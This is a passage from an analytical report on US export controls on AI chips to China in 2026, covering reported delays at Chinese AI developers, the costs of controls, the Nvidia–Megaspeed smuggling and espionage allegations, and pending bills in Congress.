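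Early reports from Chinese companies are consistent with an effect of this size. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A developer's newest model is on average half a release interval old, so this change alone would make Moonshot's best model about three months older on average.

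Z.ai missed its November 2026 target for releasing GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters. One of the people said this was partly because of better American defences against distillation, and that the chip rule could now delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later. In the meantime the company released GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it perform like one three or four times larger. If outside tests confirm this, Z.ai has improved performance through efficiency rather than size.

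Larger companies have reported trouble too. Tencent said in November its next model would be late, and Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

None of this evidence separates the effect of the government's restrictions from other causes. American developers blocked more distillation at about the time the government restricted renting, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* treats the two as combined pressure. Z.ai's model was already late when the chip rule took effect on 19 November, so the rule can't explain the first part of that delay. Chinese executives may also blame Washington for problems they caused themselves.

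Chhabra said in July that the United States could have been "a year to 18 months ahead" without distillation, an estimate that nobody outside Anthropic can check. The formula's figure of seventeen months for 2025 falls within that range, but this may be a coincidence.

### The case against controls

Export controls reduce American companies' sales. Nvidia earned about $17 billion in China in the financial year ending in January 2025, or about 13% of its revenue, and expected the restrictions on its H20 chip to cost up to $5.5 billion in unsold stock and commitments. Companies spend part of this income on research, so a smaller market could eventually weaken the American lead in chips.

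The reply to the argument about lost sales is that other customers buy the chips during a shortage. Asian data centres began approaching American clients soon after the November rule. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in November, according to The Business Times. The decline is modest given the loss of so many Chinese customers, though prices may not have finished adjusting. The argument about lost sales would be stronger if the AI boom ended and chips became plentiful.

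A more serious objection is that controls push China to make its own chips. Huang and his allies argue that selling to China keeps its developers dependent on American technology, and that Washington could later use this dependence as leverage. Supporters of controls reply that China decided to become self-reliant long ago and discouraged purchases of the H20 even when the chip was available.

On Rhodium Group's numbers, the benefit of strict enforcement depends on whether it causes Chinese chipmaking to succeed. If Chinese chipmaking would succeed or fail regardless of American policy, strict enforcement leaves the United States with a larger advantage either way. But if strict enforcement is what makes it succeed, the American advantage in 2030 would be fivefold, the same as under looser controls if Chinese chipmaking struggled. The United States would have given up the revenue and gained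 nothing by that date. Both assumptions are extreme, and the truth probably lies between them. Controls on chipmaking tools also matter, because they make it harder for China to build working factories, however determined it is.

China has also retaliated effectively. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States the day after Washington tightened chip controls. In October 2025, soon after Washington extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for motors, magnets and weapons. The two governments then suspended their new measures for a year. Supporters of controls can propose finding other sources of these minerals, but that will take years. Until then, each new chip rule will expose manufacturers to further retaliation, a harm that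 Nvidia's accounts and models' test scores don't measure.

The newest argument for strict controls comes from people who want to slow American AI down. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and many China hawks think the United States can safely slow its own development only if China slows down as well. Amodei's plan calls for waits of 60 to 90 days. By the rough figures above, strict enforcement would lengthen China's lag by a little under three months in 2027, enough for about one such wait.

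### The Nvidia allegations of November 2026

In early November 2026, a scandal at Nvidia made the debate more urgent. The accusations concern espionage, smuggling and the government's response, and the evidence for each is different.

The espionage allegation comes from the New York Times and its unnamed sources. According to Cole's *Who is Alice Huang?* (2026), the newspaper reported that Beijing had recruited Alice Huang to collect intelligence on Jensen Huang while she was an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought large numbers of Nvidia's chips. She and Jensen Huang are not related, and he has admitted that they had an affair. People with knowledge of US intelligence reports later said that she had been in touch with an officer of China's Ministry of State Security from spring 2025 to autumn 2026, and that her business partner, Kang Wei, had worked with the ministry,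 according to The New York Times' *US tracked Alice Huang’s contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026). Neither she nor Kang responded to the newspaper's questions.

US officials gave congressional staff a less definite account, saying that the ministry may have been watching Alice Huang and that it sought information from her after the affair began, according to CBS News' *Chinese intel may have surveilled Alice Huang amid affair with Nvidia CEO*. Such contact could mean she was a willing agent, a reluctant source or a target. Trump and other allies of Jensen Huang have questioned whether she was a spy. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang (2026) said that he had never given her sensitive or confidential information.

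The smuggling allegation matters more for export controls. On 8 December the Justice Department unsealed an indictment accusing a Chinese electronics executive of conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China on Megaspeed's behalf, according to Scripps News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* names the executive as Shuwei Shao. Prosecutors have yet to prove the charge. They are still examining Megaspeed's own role, and the company denies wrongdoing.

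The New York Times reported that some of Megaspeed's chips went to data centres in South-East Asia that served Alibaba and other Chinese companies. This differs from smuggling because the chips stayed outside China and the government did not introduce its specific rule on renting until November 2026. Estimates of Chinese compute should include both rented and smuggled chips, but only the smuggled chips would show that border enforcement had failed.

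Jensen Huang conceded to the committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (quoted in Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). But he maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. His denial concerns what Nvidia believed, so it could be true even if large numbers of chips reached China.

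The third set of accusations concerns the government. According to press reports summarised by Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and held off for months on adding the company to the Entity List. It added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian entities on 23 November, after the scandal broke. The New York Times reported that advisers had told Trump at least twice about Alice Huang's links to Chinese intelligence and that he played down the concern. If these accounts are accurate, the controls were weak partly because of decisions in Washington, and a stricter threshold would not have fixed the problem.

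Huang resigned in November but was chief executive again by the time of the hearing, where both parties attacked him. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, who wants to rein in AI development at home, accused Huang of lying to justify his sales to China and said that no American she had met wanted the Chinese military to use American AI. Senators can therefore support the same controls whether or not they want the United States to race.

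### The bills in Congress

Three bills would write tighter controls into law, where a president could not reverse them as easily as a BIS rule:

- **The AI Overwatch Act** would block sales of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.
- **The Chip Security Act**, as its sponsors introduced it in 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location and would oblige exporters to report signs of diversion.
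- **The Match Act** deals with chipmaking equipment, including ASML's machines.

Location checks would help against smuggling, and limits on equipment would slow Chinese chipmaking, which is the largest uncertainty in Rhodium Group's estimates for 2030. The ban in the AI Overwatch Act would not by itself end the H200 sales that Trump allowed, because the H200 belongs to the generation before Blackwell. Rhodium Group's strict-enforcement scenario assumes that those sales stop.

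In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that removed a similar proposal, the Gain AI Act, from the annual defence bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Huang still argues that the world's AI should run on American technology, though he now adds that American customers should get the most advanced chips first and be able to buy more of them than anyone else. On the other side, Derek Scissors and Audrye Wong of the American Enterprise Institute wrote in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026) that Washington can't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China. Their article came out as Commerce was adding Megaspeed to the Entity List.

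The bills were already moving before Kimi K3 and the scandal, so neither produced them. Reports that the Senate would add all three bills to its defence bill appeared on 14 July, two days before K3's release (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Chang objected that the measures would bring "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains.

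The scandal seems to have improved the bills' chances. Lawmakers and campaigners said so on 10 November in Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026), when the bills were still being considered for inclusion. Scott approved them in early December, shortly before he questioned Huang in public.

All three are in the U.S. House of Representatives' final version of the defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which is dated 8 December and also covers military pay, intelligence agencies, water projects and forests. Members will have many reasons to vote for it, so its passage would be weak evidence of how close they think China is. On 9 December The Business Times reported that Congress was on track to pass the controls within days. They would still need the president's signature. The Senate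 Banking Committee has asked Lutnick to testify on 17 December and has authorised a subpoena in case he refuses.
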